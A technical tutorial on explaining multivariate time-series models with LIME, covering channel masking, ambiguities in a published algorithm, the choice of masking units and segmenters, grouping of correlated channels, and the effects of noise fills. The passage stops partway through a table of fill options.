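# Explaining multivariate time-series models with LIME: masking whole channels and reading the weights

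## LIME, multivariate time series and the channel-masking procedure

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a technique for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model that is too complicated to interpret directly. The user alters the input many times, records the model's output for each altered copy, and fits a linear model to the results. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. A large coefficient means that removing the corresponding part of the input changes the output a lot.

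LIME was introduced in 2016 and was first used on text and images. Researchers have since adapted it to other kinds of data, including multivariate time series, which record several quantities over the same period. One adaptation treats each quantity as a single unit. For example, to find out whether heart rate mattered to a prediction about a patient, the user replaces the whole heart-rate recording with random numbers and checks whether the output changes.

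### The window and the model

A multivariate time series is a table of numbers with one row per time step and one column, or *channel*, per variable. A model usually takes a fixed-length stretch of the series, called a *window*, and LIME explains the model's prediction for that window. With T time steps and C channels, the window is a T by C array X, and the entry $x_{t,c}$ is the value of channel c at step t. *Clinical Intervention Prediction and Understanding using Deep Networks* (Suresh, Hunt and colleagues, 2017) uses data of this shape: hourly intensive-care records in six-hour windows, with 29 vital signs and laboratory values among the channels.

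A channel can come from a neural network instead of an instrument. Many systems pass raw data through one network and feed the result to a second. At every time step, the first network produces a list of numbers called an embedding, and each position in that list is a channel for the second network.

The model is a function f that takes X and returns a score, for instance the probability of a class. A common choice for series is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It works through the window row by row and keeps a running summary, the hidden state. Trained components called gates control how much of the old summary survives each step and how much of the new row goes in. In the notation of Suresh and colleagues, adjusted to a window of length T:

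$$h_1,\dots,h_T=\mathrm{LSTM}(x_1,\dots,x_T),\qquad \hat y=\mathrm{softmax}(W h_T+b)$$

Here $x_t$ is row t of the window, $h_t$ is the hidden state after that row, W and b are learned parameters, and softmax turns the result into probabilities that add up to one. The score f(X) is one entry of $\hat y$. The LSTM of Suresh and colleagues had two layers of 512 units and over three million learned parameters, and nobody can tell from reading those parameters whether sodium mattered.

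Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, group methods for explaining a trained model by whether they trace gradients back through the network, perturb its input, or approximate it with a simpler model. LIME perturbs the input to build a simpler approximation of the network. It doesn't need access to the network's internals, only the ability to compute f on inputs the user chooses.

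### The LIME objective

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, distinguished the features a model uses from a representation people can understand. A text classifier may use word embeddings, for example, but people understand words more easily. So they described each altered input with a list of ones and zeros, one entry per word, where 1 means the word is present and 0 means it is absent. For images, each entry stands for a super-pixel, a contiguous patch of similar pixels, and 0 means the patch is grayed out. For a multivariate series, this list, or *mask*, can have C entries, one per channel, with 1 for a channel kept and 0 for a channel replaced.

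The explanation is then the solution of an optimisation problem:

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\ \ \mathcal L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

- x is the input under explanation, and f is the opaque model.
- G is a family of simple models, and g is one member of it. The g that wins is the *surrogate*.
- $\pi_x$ measures how close an altered input is to x.
- $\mathcal L$ measures how badly g reproduces f near x.
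- $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on the complexity of g.
- $\xi(x)$ is the resulting explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues used linear surrogates, $g(z')=w\cdot z'$, where $z'$ is a mask and w holds one weight per entry. They measured the misfit with a weighted squared error:

$$\mathcal L(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_x(z_i)\,\bigl(f(z_i)-g(z'_i)\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z_i)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z_i)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

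The sum runs over N altered samples, each pairing a mask $z'_i$ with the input $z_i$ it produces. D is a distance, and σ sets how fast a sample's weight falls as that distance grows. The original LIME paper suggests cosine distance for text and straight-line distance for images. To draw a mask, LIME first picks at random how many entries to keep and then which ones. In that paper, Ω allows at most K nonzero weights, to keep the list short for the reader. LIME approximates the solution by selecting K entries with the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then fitting the weights by least squares.

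The channel-masking version keeps this loss but changes Ω from a limit on the number of weights to the *ridge regression* penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This penalty shrinks every weight toward zero without removing any.

A small invented example shows what the surrogate has to work with. Take a window with three channels and a model whose scores on five masks are these:

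| Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 |

The function $0.25+0.40z_1+0.05z_2-0.10z_3$ reproduces every row, so with no penalty the three *channel weights* are 0.40, 0.05 and −0.10. Channel 1 raises the score a lot and channel 3 lowers it a little. The constant 0.25 is the score when random numbers fill all three channels. The formula of Ribeiro and colleagues has no constant, but a fit to masks usually needs one because a model seldom returns zero for a window of noise. With real models, a function of this form rarely fits every sample exactly, so the weights are usually a compromise across the samples.

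The purpose of explaining a model with LIME is to catch models that succeed for bad reasons, which accuracy alone does not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The words "Posting", "Host" and "Re" were among those with the largest weights. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

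"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, acknowledges that any choice of mask limits what an explanation can show. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain the label, because the tone is in every patch. Similarly, if a time-series model responds to the delay between a rise in one channel and a rise in another, a list of channels can show at best that both matter.

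### Why a series has no ready-made words

Text divides into words, and standard algorithms divide images into patches that usually match something a person would recognise. Schlegel, Vo and colleagues (2021) point out in *TS-MULE* that time series have no equivalent. If a series is cut into pieces of equal length, the pattern that matters may be longer than one piece, or a cut may fall in the middle of it. One could search for recurring patterns first, but even optimised searches can take time that grows with the square of the series' length. They propose a set of algorithms that place the cuts where the behaviour of the series changes.

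In *LIMESegment* (2022), Sivill and Flach framed the adaptation of LIME to time series as three open questions: what a meaningful representation is, how to perturb a series realistically, and what counts as a neighbourhood around it. Only the first question concerns where to divide a series into segments.

A multivariate series is already divided into channels, so masking whole channels doesn't require computing a segmentation first. The channels often have names, which makes their weights easier to interpret. A doctor who reads that lactate had a large weight knows what lactate is. However, the weights don't show when in the window a channel mattered. They also don't help readers when the channels are unnamed, as with a weight on position 1,417 of an embedding with two thousand unnamed positions.

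### From feature occlusion to channel masks

Replacing a whole variable with noise predates its use with LIME. Suresh and colleagues wanted to know which measurements their LSTM relied on when it predicted, hours ahead, whether a patient would go onto or come off a treatment such as mechanical ventilation. They adapted a method from image recognition, where Zeiler and Fergus had set a region of a picture to zero and compared the new prediction with the old. Suresh and colleagues replaced one variable at a time with random draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, instead of zeros, and compared the model's performance before and after.

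They measured the effect of replacing each variable by the change in AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Replacing a single variable changed the AUC by as much as 0.30 for coming off ventilation and up to 0.12 for going onto it. The same five laboratory values had the largest effects in both cases: pH, sodium, lactate, hemoglobin and potassium. For coming off vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, replacing any one variable changed the AUC by less than 0.02. The model may still have used its input, because replacing one variable may not lower the AUC if another carries the same information.

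Like channel masking, the method replaces whole variables with noise, but the two have little else in common. Suresh and colleagues replaced one variable at a time and fitted no surrogate. Their AUC describes a whole population of patients, whereas LIME explains one window. They had rescaled the raw measurements to run from 0 to 1, so noise between 0 and 1 covered the full range of each variable across the dataset, whatever a particular patient's values were.

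Adaptations of LIME itself instead divide the series along time. *timeXplain* (2020), by Felix Mujkanovic and colleagues, divides a series into slices and replaces a slice with an average, with Gaussian noise matched to the data, or with the same stretch of another series. Emanuel Metzenthin's code package Lime-For-Time also works on time slices. *Improving Accuracy and Explainability of Online Handwriting Recognition* (2022) applied the package to recordings from a sensor-equipped pen. The researchers divided each recording into 20 slices and scored every slice separately for each of the 13 channels, which gave 260 scores per recording. They then examined the 30 most important.

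Feng and Chaspari (2022), in *Toward Knowledge-Driven Speech-Based Models of Depression*, adapted Lime-For-Time to mask only whole channels. Their model estimated the likelihood of depression from recorded speech. A first network turned each quarter-second of sound into six numbers, one for each of five vowels and one for "not a vowel", and an LSTM took the sequence of these numbers as input. Feng and Chaspari had also built a version with 2,304 numbers per step, but they chose the six-channel one for the explanation because its dimensions correspond to vowels.

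Both papers use uniform noise, but theirs does not cite Suresh and colleagues, so any borrowing is undocumented.

### Algorithm 1, step by step

Feng and Chaspari set out the procedure as their Algorithm 1. In plainer notation it runs as follows.

```
INPUT   f   the LSTM, which returns a score for a window
        X   the window to explain (T time steps, 6 channels)
        s   a similarity function for comparing two windows
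        N   how many altered windows to make

samples = empty list

repeat N times:
    X2   = a copy of X
    mask = [1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]
    m    = a random number of channels to replace
    repeat m times:
        n = a random channel that is still intact in X2
        r = a draw from a uniform distribution
        put r in place of channel n in X2
        mask[n] = 0
    store (mask, f(X2), s(X, X2)) in samples

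store ([1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], f(X), 0) in samples

w = ridge regression over samples, predicting the score
    from the mask, with the third field as sample weight

OUTPUT  w   six numbers, one weight per channel
```

Suppose that in one round m is 2 and the randomly chosen channels are those for /e/ and "not a vowel", so the mask is [1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0]. The altered window has noise in those two columns and the original values in the other four, and the LSTM returns a new score for it. The regression receives the mask, the score and a measure of how similar the altered window is to the original. Two rounds with the same mask will generally produce different scores because the noise differs, and the regression can't account for that difference because it doesn't receive the noise.

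After N rounds, the regression returns six weights, one per channel. Feng and Chaspari take the absolute value of each weight as that channel's impact on the decision.

### What the description leaves open

The paper does not describe this procedure in enough detail to program it without guessing. Feng and Chaspari's version in the conference proceedings has the same wording.

The first guess is about how much of a channel to replace. Feng and Chaspari's text describes "replacing randomly selected values of a channel", which sounds like replacing only some time steps, but their pseudocode replaces the whole channel. If only a random third of the values change, the LSTM still receives two thirds of the real signal, yet the mask still records a 0. The channel's weight would then usually be smaller for a reason unrelated to the model. The pseudocode is the more natural reading because Feng and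 Chaspari say they restrict the perturbation to the channel level. The phrase in the text may be left over from the slice-based method they started with.

It is also unclear whether r is one number or many. A single draw copied down the whole column gives a flat line at a random height, while a fresh draw for every time step gives a jagged signal between the limits. An LSTM can respond very differently to the two. The plural "values" in the text favours fresh draws.

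Feng and Chaspari draw noise from a uniform distribution with the same range as "the original nonperturbed data in that channel", which could mean the channel's minimum and maximum within the window or across the dataset. If a channel stays between 0.2 and 0.4 in the window but runs from −6 to 10 over all recordings, noise drawn from the window's range stays close to the real values, while noise drawn from the dataset's range mostly falls far from them. Suresh and colleagues in effect used the dataset's range. A program for explaining heart recordings, *lime_explanation.py*, whose project has no evident connection to the similarly named Lime-For-Time, draws between the minimum and maximum of the one signal being explained.

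The noise option in that program has a bug. Its noise function puts noise into a copy of the signal and returns the copy, but the calling function discards it. Anyone who selects this option therefore queries the model repeatedly with the unaltered signal, and every coefficient comes out as zero. The default option, which fills a slice with its own mean, changes the signal in place and works. Comparing one altered window with the original before trusting the code takes a minute and catches this kind of error.

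Algorithm 1 oddly attaches a 0 to the original window in the third field, which is the sample's weight in the regression. A sample with weight 0 contributes nothing to the squared error. If the algorithm is taken literally, Feng and Chaspari add the original prediction to the data and exclude it from the fit in the same line. Under LIME, the original should have the largest weight because it is the closest possible sample to itself.

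The 0 is probably a distance. *Source code for lime_timeseries*, from DIANNA, an explanation toolkit with its own version of LIME for time series, shows how that would work. The program puts the unaltered window first, computes each sample's distance from it, and uses a function that converts a distance of 0 into a weight of 1. If Feng and Chaspari's code does the same, the only error is that the pseudocode puts a distance in a field labelled similarity. If their code uses 0 as the weight, the effect is likely to be small, because with 1,000 altered windows of average weight 0.3, the original's weight of 1 would have been only about 1/300 of the total weight. The error would be serious if all the values in that field were distances and the regression used them as weights without converting them, because the windows least like the original would then count the most.

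Feng and Chaspari also leave out some smaller details, including N, the similarity function, the strength of the ridge penalty and whether m can be 0 or 6. Their loops run "from 0 to m" and "from 0 to N", which would replace one channel too many each time if both ends are included. They give a public address for their code, and anyone who wants to reproduce their weights should check these points there. By contrast, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) surveyed the variants of LIME in *Which LIME should I trust?* and found no available code for about half of them.

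### The choices the user has to make

Anyone who runs the procedure on a new model has to make six choices, and another person needs to know all six to repeat the result. Researchers working on closely related problems have made each choice differently.

1. The unit to mask. Feng and Chaspari mask whole channels, and the handwriting study masked slices of channels. A 2025 study of brain recordings, *High-gamma and beta bursts in the left supramarginal gyrus*, started from code for a single signal and scattered the altered segments at random across all its channels.
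2. The fill, meaning the values that go in place of a masked channel. Uniform noise needs a range, and a decision between one draw and many. DIANNA offers a mean as well as noise.
3. The distribution of masks. Feng and Chaspari follow Ribeiro and colleagues in drawing the number of units first and then the units. The author of *lime_explanation.py* flips a fair coin for each unit, so that most masks replace about half of them and very few replace only one.
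4. The sample weights. These depend on a distance and on a width σ, and the distance can compare the altered series with the original, as in DIANNA, or only the masks, as Knab and colleagues write it. With masks alone, two samples that replace the same number of channels get the same weight however wild the noise was.
5. The penalty. A ridge regression needs a strength for it, and a strong penalty shrinks every weight. *lime_explanation.py* has an ordinary linear regression with no penalty at all.
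6. The reading. Feng and Chaspari rank channels by absolute weight, which discards the direction of the effect. The handwriting researchers kept the sign and coloured each slice green or red, according to whether it pushed the model's output up or down.

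## Choosing the unit to mask, whole channels or time segments

LIME can only give a weight to something the masks switch on and off. If the mask has one entry per channel, the weights show which variables mattered, and if it has one entry per time segment, covering all channels at once, they show which segments mattered. To show which variables mattered in which segments, the mask needs a separate entry for each channel in each segment. The user therefore has to choose the unit to mask before calling the model.

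### Four units and their cost

Consider a window with 6 channels and 200 time steps, recorded ten times a second, so that it lasts 20 seconds. The user could also cut it into ten segments of two seconds each. That gives four possible units:

| Unit | What the weights show | Number of weights | Model calls at ten per weight | Possible masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel (C) | Which variable | 6 | 60 | 64 |
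| Time segment (S) | When | 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| Channel-segment cell (C × S) | Which variable, in which two seconds | 60 | 600 | about $10^{18}$ |
| Single point (C × T) | Which variable, at which step | 1,200 | 12,000 | about $10^{361}$ |

Ten calls per weight is an arbitrary number, chosen to make the rows comparable. With six channels, the user can run every possible mask several times, with fresh noise each time. With 1,200 points, 1,000 calls are too few to determine the weights. A ridge regression still returns 1,200 weights because its penalty selects one of the many solutions that fit.

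The real cost of small units rises faster than the table suggests. As *timeXplain* points out, the impact of a unit is roughly the sum of the impacts of its parts. A channel with a weight of 0.40, spread evenly over ten segments, becomes ten cells with weights of about 0.04. Suppose the masks replace each unit with probability one half, all samples count equally, and there are many more samples than units. The standard error of a weight is then about

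$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\frac{2s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where N is the number of samples and s is the scatter of the model's outputs around the surrogate. The number of units does not appear in the formula. If s stays the same, a weight one tenth the size needs 100 times as many samples for the same relative precision.

Mujkanovic and colleagues found no formula for the best number of units. In *timeXplain*, they advise repeating the explanation and picking the largest number of units whose weights stay stable. In their experiments on single-channel series, they used one slice for every five time steps, up to 30 slices, and averaged ten runs of 1,000 altered copies each.

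### What a whole-channel weight hides

Suppose replacing channel A lowers the score by 0.40, entirely because of one two-second segment, while channel B contributes 0.04 in each of the ten segments. If the effects are additive, both channels get a weight of 0.40. A reader can't tell the brief event in A from the steady influence of B by looking at these weights, although the two would call for different follow-up.

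A channel's effects at different times can also cancel. A channel that raises the score by 0.30 early in the window and lowers it by 0.30 later gets a weight of zero, the same as a channel the model ignores. Time segments have a similar weakness, since one channel's positive effect can offset another's negative effect within the same two-second segment. *CoLaX* (2026), a method for explaining time-series classifiers, masks time segments across all channels. Its mask has one entry per time step, so the result is a single curve over time.

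Cells avoid both problems but give more units to mask. A compromise is to mask whole channels first, then split only the two with the largest weights into ten segments each and leave the other four whole. That makes 24 units instead of 60. However, a channel whose effects cancel out will look unimportant in the first round and stay whole in the next.

### Where to cut the time axis

Getting weights for time segments requires deciding where each segment begins and ends. TS-MULE, a toolkit by Schlegel and colleagues, offers several algorithms for this.

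The simplest method is uniform segmentation, which cuts the series into pieces of equal length. Exponential segmentation makes each piece about 2.7 times as long as the one before. Rounded down, the pieces of a 200-step window have lengths 1, 2, 7, 20 and 54, and the last takes the remaining 116 steps. Schlegel and colleagues see the long final piece as a benefit because it emphasizes the latest points. But a single LIME weight then covers more than half the window, so LIME can't locate the important steps within that piece.

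Two other algorithms start from the matrix profile, which lists the distance between each subsequence of a chosen length and the most similar subsequence elsewhere in the series. Low values mark recurring patterns, and high values mark unusual ones. The slope algorithm places cuts where the profile changes most steeply. The bin algorithm divides the profile's range into levels and joins neighbouring time steps at the same level. Because the subsequences overlap, a time step can belong to two levels, and the user chooses whether it takes the lower or the higher.

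The last algorithm uses SAX, a method that turns a series into letters according to how high its values are. With three letters, a series might become aaabbaccc. Each run of a repeated or single letter is a segment, so this series has four. The algorithm starts with three letters and adds more until it reaches roughly the number of segments the user asked for.

In *LIMESegment*, Sivill and Flach divide the series with a segmenter of their own. According to slides from the University of Würzburg's *lecture 5*, it moves a short window along the series and finds, for each position, the other position with the highest correlation. If the best match is the next position along, it joins the two. It then merges pieces with similar ratios of mean to standard deviation until the requested number remains. Sivill and Flach fill masked segments with a persistent background frequency. They measure how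 near each masked series is to the original with dynamic time warping, a distance that first stretches the two series to line them up. The surrogate is a ridge regression, as in channel masking.

Elaborate segmentation methods are probably not worth the trouble. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) compared eight segmenters, including the one from *LIMESegment*, on five datasets and four classifiers. They used SHAP, a relative of LIME that assigns each unit its average effect over the different orders in which the units can be restored. The number of segments affected the quality of the explanations more than the choice of segmenter did, and equal-length segments usually did as well as the alternatives or better. One reason is that the other algorithms often produced nearly equal segments.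 The main exception was a set of star-brightness recordings with 4,767 time steps, where three algorithms produced very uneven segments and the ranking depended on how the researchers scored the explanations.

When segments differ in length, each weight needs to be divided by its segment's length before time steps are compared. A 50-step segment with a weight of 0.50 has a larger total effect than a 5-step segment with a weight of 0.20, but the shorter segment has four times the effect per step (0.04 against 0.01). Papadeas and colleagues found that dividing by length improved their scores in the vast majority of cases. The division doesn't change the ranking of segments of equal length. Schlegel and colleagues call uniform segmentation a good starting point, though their best segmenter varied with the data and the model.

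### Masks that mix channels and time

A program can also mask both channels and time segments in the same run. The mask generator in DIANNA, an explanation toolkit, produces three kinds of mask for a multivariate series. A third of the masks remove whole channels, a third remove time segments from all channels together, and a third combine the two, keeping a value only if both its channel and its time step are kept.

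The user sets p, the probability that any one value survives. If the combined masks kept channels and time steps each with probability p, a value would survive with probability p², so DIANNA uses the square root of p for each part. For p = 0.5, each part keeps about 71%, and the product is 50%. At this setting, the pure channel masks remove exactly three channels from the six-channel window, while the combined masks remove one or two.

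The program chooses new stretches of time for each mask. It draws a short row of random numbers, eight by default, and interpolates between them to get a smooth curve as long as the window. It then masks the steps where the curve is lowest, so neighbouring steps tend to be masked together. This avoids relying on one fixed segmentation, but it leaves a regression with no fixed segments to weight.

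For someone who only wants channel weights, a third of these model calls are wasted, because a mask that treats all channels alike can't show differences between them. DIANNA's LIME explainer, *lime_timeseries*, has separate settings for the number of slices and the number of samples. Both default to 1, so the user has to change them to get a usable explanation.

### Why single points work badly

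Masking single points seems to offer the most detail, but a long recording can contain hundreds of thousands of them. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) used a model that predicted whether an intensive-care patient's circulation would fail within the next 12 hours. Its input was 231 variables recorded every five minutes for seven days, or 231 × 2,016 = 465,696 points.

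Yadav and Subbian applied 14 explanation methods to the records of two patients. Two of the methods, feature ablation and feature permutation, alter one point at a time, and their maps looked like Gaussian noise. They also compared explanations for predictions made five minutes apart, while each patient was already in circulatory failure. Many of the methods gave very different maps for the two moments, although the patient's state had probably changed little.

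The evidence is thin, since the researchers judged the maps of two patients by eye and had no record of which points the model used. The number of values is still a good reason to avoid masking single points. Changing one of 465,696 values will rarely move the output much, and testing each value once takes almost half a million model calls to explain one prediction. Masking whole channels would reduce the number of units to 231.

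*TIMING* (2025), which adapts a gradient-based method to time series, masks segments instead of random points because the scattered points that remain may not preserve any meaningful pattern. When they don't, the altered series is more likely to be an *off-distribution input*, one unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output on it may be arbitrary.

Researchers who want a score for every point now usually train the mask. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) uses a mask with one entry per point and trains a network to learn a probability for each entry, because searching through all such masks is intractable. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) describes learned masks as more successful on time series than adaptations of LIME and SHAP, though it proposes a learned mask itself. Yadav and Subbian also preferred learned masks, because the resulting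 maps changed smoothly over time. However, Dynamask, one of the two methods they recommended, penalizes abrupt changes, so its maps would be smoother even if they were no more accurate.

### Locating the channel and the time together

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanation methods could find the right channel at the right time. They built 70 artificial datasets, most with 50 channels and 50 time steps. They filled each series with random signals, then added a constant to a known block of cells for one class and subtracted it for the other. Only that block could help a model tell the classes apart, so a good explanation should pick cells from it.

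Ismail and colleagues trained several kinds of network and reported results for those with more than 95% accuracy. The explanation methods they tested included feature ablation and a sampling version of Shapley values, both of which replace parts of the input, but not LIME. The methods generally found the right time steps but marked almost every channel in those steps as important. For LSTMs, replacing the highest-ranked cells reduced accuracy about as much as replacing cells ranked at random. Rearranging the same data as a single long channel made the importance maps readable.

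Their remedy first scores each time step by how much the explanation changes when all channels are blanked at that step. It then scores each channel in the same way and multiplies the two scores. On a convolutional network, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve for a simple gradient method from 0.331 to 0.399 when the block stayed in place, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved between samples.

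The channel score comes from blanking a channel over the whole window, so multiplying it by a time segment's score can hide when the channel matters. Suppose channel A matters only in the first half and channel B only in the second, equally strongly. Both channels get the same score, and so do both halves. The product is therefore the same for all four combinations of channel and half, including the two that don't matter. Masking each combination separately can distinguish those two from the two that do.

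Later methods have done better but haven't solved the problem. Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, ran a similar test with 12 channels and 100 time steps. They measured overlap as the number of cells shared by the explanation and the true pattern, divided by the number in either. Kernel SHAP fits a linear model to masked inputs, much as LIME does. With every point treated as a unit, it had an average overlap of 0.08. A method based on time segments reached 0.32, and Kim and Park's own method, which uses groups of channels within a segment as units, reached 0.40. They acknowledge that the test may favour their method, because they built the true patterns from the same kind of unit.

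*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) also found that when each value in a series depends on earlier ones, some methods designed for time series can't distinguish a direct effect of an early value from an effect that passes through a later value of another channel. Masking smaller units doesn't remove that ambiguity.

### When to group correlated channels

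A whole channel can be too small a unit when two channels carry the same information. For example, a model might return 0.9 if at least one of them is intact and 0.3 if both are replaced with noise. Replacing either channel alone then doesn't change the output. If the masks replace each channel with probability one half and all samples count equally, LIME gives each channel a weight of 0.30, because replacing it changes the output only when the other is also replaced. A single mask entry that covers both channels gets a weight of 0.60, the full effect.

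The problem grows with the number of duplicates. If any one of ten channels is enough on its own, each weight falls to 0.60/512, or about 0.001, and the most important information in the window looks irrelevant. This is a real risk with embeddings, where many positions may carry overlapping information.

Kim and Park form groups from the training data with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, which can detect relationships that ordinary correlation misses. For channels d and d′ and n observations,

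$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X_d,X_{d'})=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(HK_dHK_{d'})$$

Here $K_d$ is an n by n table of how similar each pair of observed values in channel d is, H subtracts the averages, and tr adds up the diagonal of the product. The HSIC value is large when time points that look alike in one channel also tend to look alike in the other. The program computes it for every pair of channels and uses spectral clustering to group strongly related channels. It picks the number of groups from the largest gap between successive eigenvalues of a matrix derived from the HSIC values.

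Grouping the channels reduced 12 channels to 8 groups in heart recordings and 11 to 6 in stock-market data. Most of the groups make sense. For example, the 10-day and 20-day moving averages of the stock index ended up together, as did the opening, low and closing prices. But the daily high got a group of its own, which is strange because it usually moves with the other three prices. Looking through the groups before using them can catch such cases.

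Kim and Park tested whether grouping helped by replacing the highest-ranked cells step by step and measuring how much the model's error grew. A larger increase means the model depended more on those cells.

| Grouping | Activity recognition | Electrical load | Heart recordings | Stock returns (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC | 3.225 | 28.339 | 0.128 | 11.1 |
| Ordinary correlation | 2.714 | 24.103 | 0.119 | 8.3 |
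| None | 2.053 | 22.108 | 0.110 | 7.7 |
| Random | 1.680 | 16.241 | 0.087 | 5.8 |

Random groups did worse than no groups on every dataset, so having fewer units does not help by itself. Ordinary correlation, which is much simpler to compute, gave between about a fifth and just over half of the gain from HSIC. These results come from Shapley values on groups of channels within time segments. A ridge regression on whole-channel masks has the same problem with duplicates, but the gains may not be equally large.

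Grouping makes most sense when channels duplicate one another, or when replacing only one would create an impossible combination, such as a daily low above the daily high. It is a poor choice for deciding between channels, for instance which of two sensors could be removed, because the group's weight can't be divided between its members afterwards. Members with opposite effects can also cancel each other out.

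The groups should normally stay the same for every window, or their weights won't be comparable between predictions. Kim and Park tested recomputing the groups for each time segment on artificial data in which the relationships between channels changed midway. The average overlap with the true pattern rose only from 0.531 to 0.545, which was less than the variation between runs, and each explanation took 1.7 times as long.

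## Choosing what to put in place of a masked channel

Most models can't accept a window with a missing column, so a masked channel has to be filled with other values, and these become the baseline for the channel's weight. If a temperature channel is filled with a typical temperature, the weight shows how far the patient's own readings moved the prediction from what typical readings would have given. If it is filled with random noise, the baseline is a temperature that jumps by several degrees between readings, which probably never happened in the training data.

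### The statistics of uniform noise

Suppose a channel's observed range runs from m to M, and the program draws a fresh, independent number from that range for every time step. The resulting fill $u_1,\dots,u_T$ has these properties:

$$\mathbb E[u_t]=\frac{m+M}{2},\quad \mathrm{SD}(u_t)=\frac{M-m}{\sqrt{12}},\quad \mathbb E\,|u_{t+1}-u_t|=\frac{M-m}{3},\quad \mathrm{corr}(u_t,u_{t+1})=0$$

The mean is the midpoint of the range, or *midrange*. Two independent draws lie a third of the range apart on average, so the third quantity is the average jump from one step to the next. The zero correlation means one value gives no information about the next.

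Uniform noise drawn from a channel's range in the dataset depends only on the channel's minimum and maximum. If a sensor that normally reads between 0 and 10 once recorded 100 by mistake, the noise has a mean of 50, and 90% of the draws are higher than any genuine reading. Using the 1st and 99th percentiles instead of the minimum and maximum avoids this.

Even with a correct range, the noise may look nothing like the channel. For example, a channel might stay at 0 for 120 steps, climb steadily to 10 over the next 40 and return to 0 over the last 40. It ranges from 0 to 10 and has a mean of 2.

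| | The channel | Uniform noise from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Average jump between steps | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Correlation between neighbouring steps | 0.999 | 0 |

The original channel and its replacement have similar standard deviations, but the replacement's average is higher by 3 and its changes from one step to the next are 33 times as large. A model could respond to either difference, and you can't tell which from the weight.

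Uniform noise shifts a channel's level whenever the channel's mean differs from its midrange. Most days have little or no rain, for example, but uniform noise makes almost every day wet and the average day half as wet as the wettest on record. For a yes-or-no channel, such as whether a patient is on a ventilator, the noise consists of values like 0.37, which correspond to neither yes nor no.

### One draw or many

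If the program repeats one draw for the whole window, as Feng and Chaspari's pseudocode allows, the fill is a flat line. Across many altered windows, the fill values have the same mean and standard deviation as they would with a fresh draw at each time step, but they don't change within a window.

Choosing between fresh draws and one repeated draw can determine whether a channel gets any weight. Suppose a model returns 1 if the channel in the example exceeds 8 at any step, and 0 otherwise. The original window scores 1. With 200 fresh draws, the chance that none exceeds 8 is $0.8^{200}$, or about $4\times10^{-20}$, so the model still returns 1 and the channel gets a weight of zero, even though it is the only channel the model uses. With one repeated draw, the value exceeds 8 in only a fifth of the altered windows, so the average score falls to 0.2 and the weight is 0.8.

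Repeating a single draw isn't always better than using fresh draws. The average of 200 fresh draws has a standard deviation of 0.2 around 5, compared with 2.9 for a single repeated draw. If the model responds to the channel's average level, repeating a draw therefore makes the outputs scatter more, and the user needs more samples. It also produces a flat line, which may have its own meaning, such as a loose sensor.

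### The window's range and channels that don't change

If a channel is constant over the window, its minimum and maximum there are equal, so noise drawn from that range replaces every value with itself. Masking the channel then doesn't change the model's output, and the channel's weight is zero, apart from any error in the regression, however much the model uses the channel.

For example, a model may predict an infection because a patient's temperature has been 39.5 °C for six hours. If the fill is drawn from the window's range, it is 39.5 °C at every step, so masking changes nothing and temperature appears irrelevant. If it is drawn from a dataset range of 34 to 42 °C, it averages 38 °C, and the weight can show that the fever mattered.

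A channel that stays between 39.4 and 39.6 °C has nearly the same problem. Noise from the window's range scrambles the order of the values but barely changes their level, so the weight mostly shows whether the model uses the channel's fluctuations. Noise from the dataset's range changes the level as well.

Constant channels are common. A machine setting may not change for hours, and a hospital may measure a blood value once a day and repeat it in every hourly record until the next test. In an embedding, some positions may be zero throughout the window.

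The problem also affects fills other than uniform noise. A fill computed only from the channel's own values in the window, such as their mean or a shuffled copy, usually leaves a constant channel unchanged. Before using such a fill, the user can compare each channel's range in the window with its range in the dataset. If the window range is a tiny fraction of the dataset range, the user should report the channel as untested rather than unimportant.

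Using the dataset's range also has a drawback. If heart rates in the dataset run from 30 to 200, the fill jumps by 57 beats per minute on average from one reading to the next, which no real heart does.

### Other fills, and the menu in CHAP

*Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three ways to remove part of a series: set it to a default value, replace it with a sample from a fixed distribution, or replace it with a sample from a model that takes the rest of the data into account. Uniform noise is an example of the second.

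The *explain-lime Command Reference* lists seven fills for the LIME command in CHAP, a disease-forecasting platform from the health-software project DHIS2. By default, the command divides each variable into ten time segments, but setting the number of segments to one should make it mask whole channels. The table gives CHAP's options for masking whole channels, along with some fills it lacks.

| Fill | Option in CHAP | What it assumes | Does it alter a constant channel? |
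|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | constant | Zero is neutral for this channel | Yes, unless the constant is 0 |
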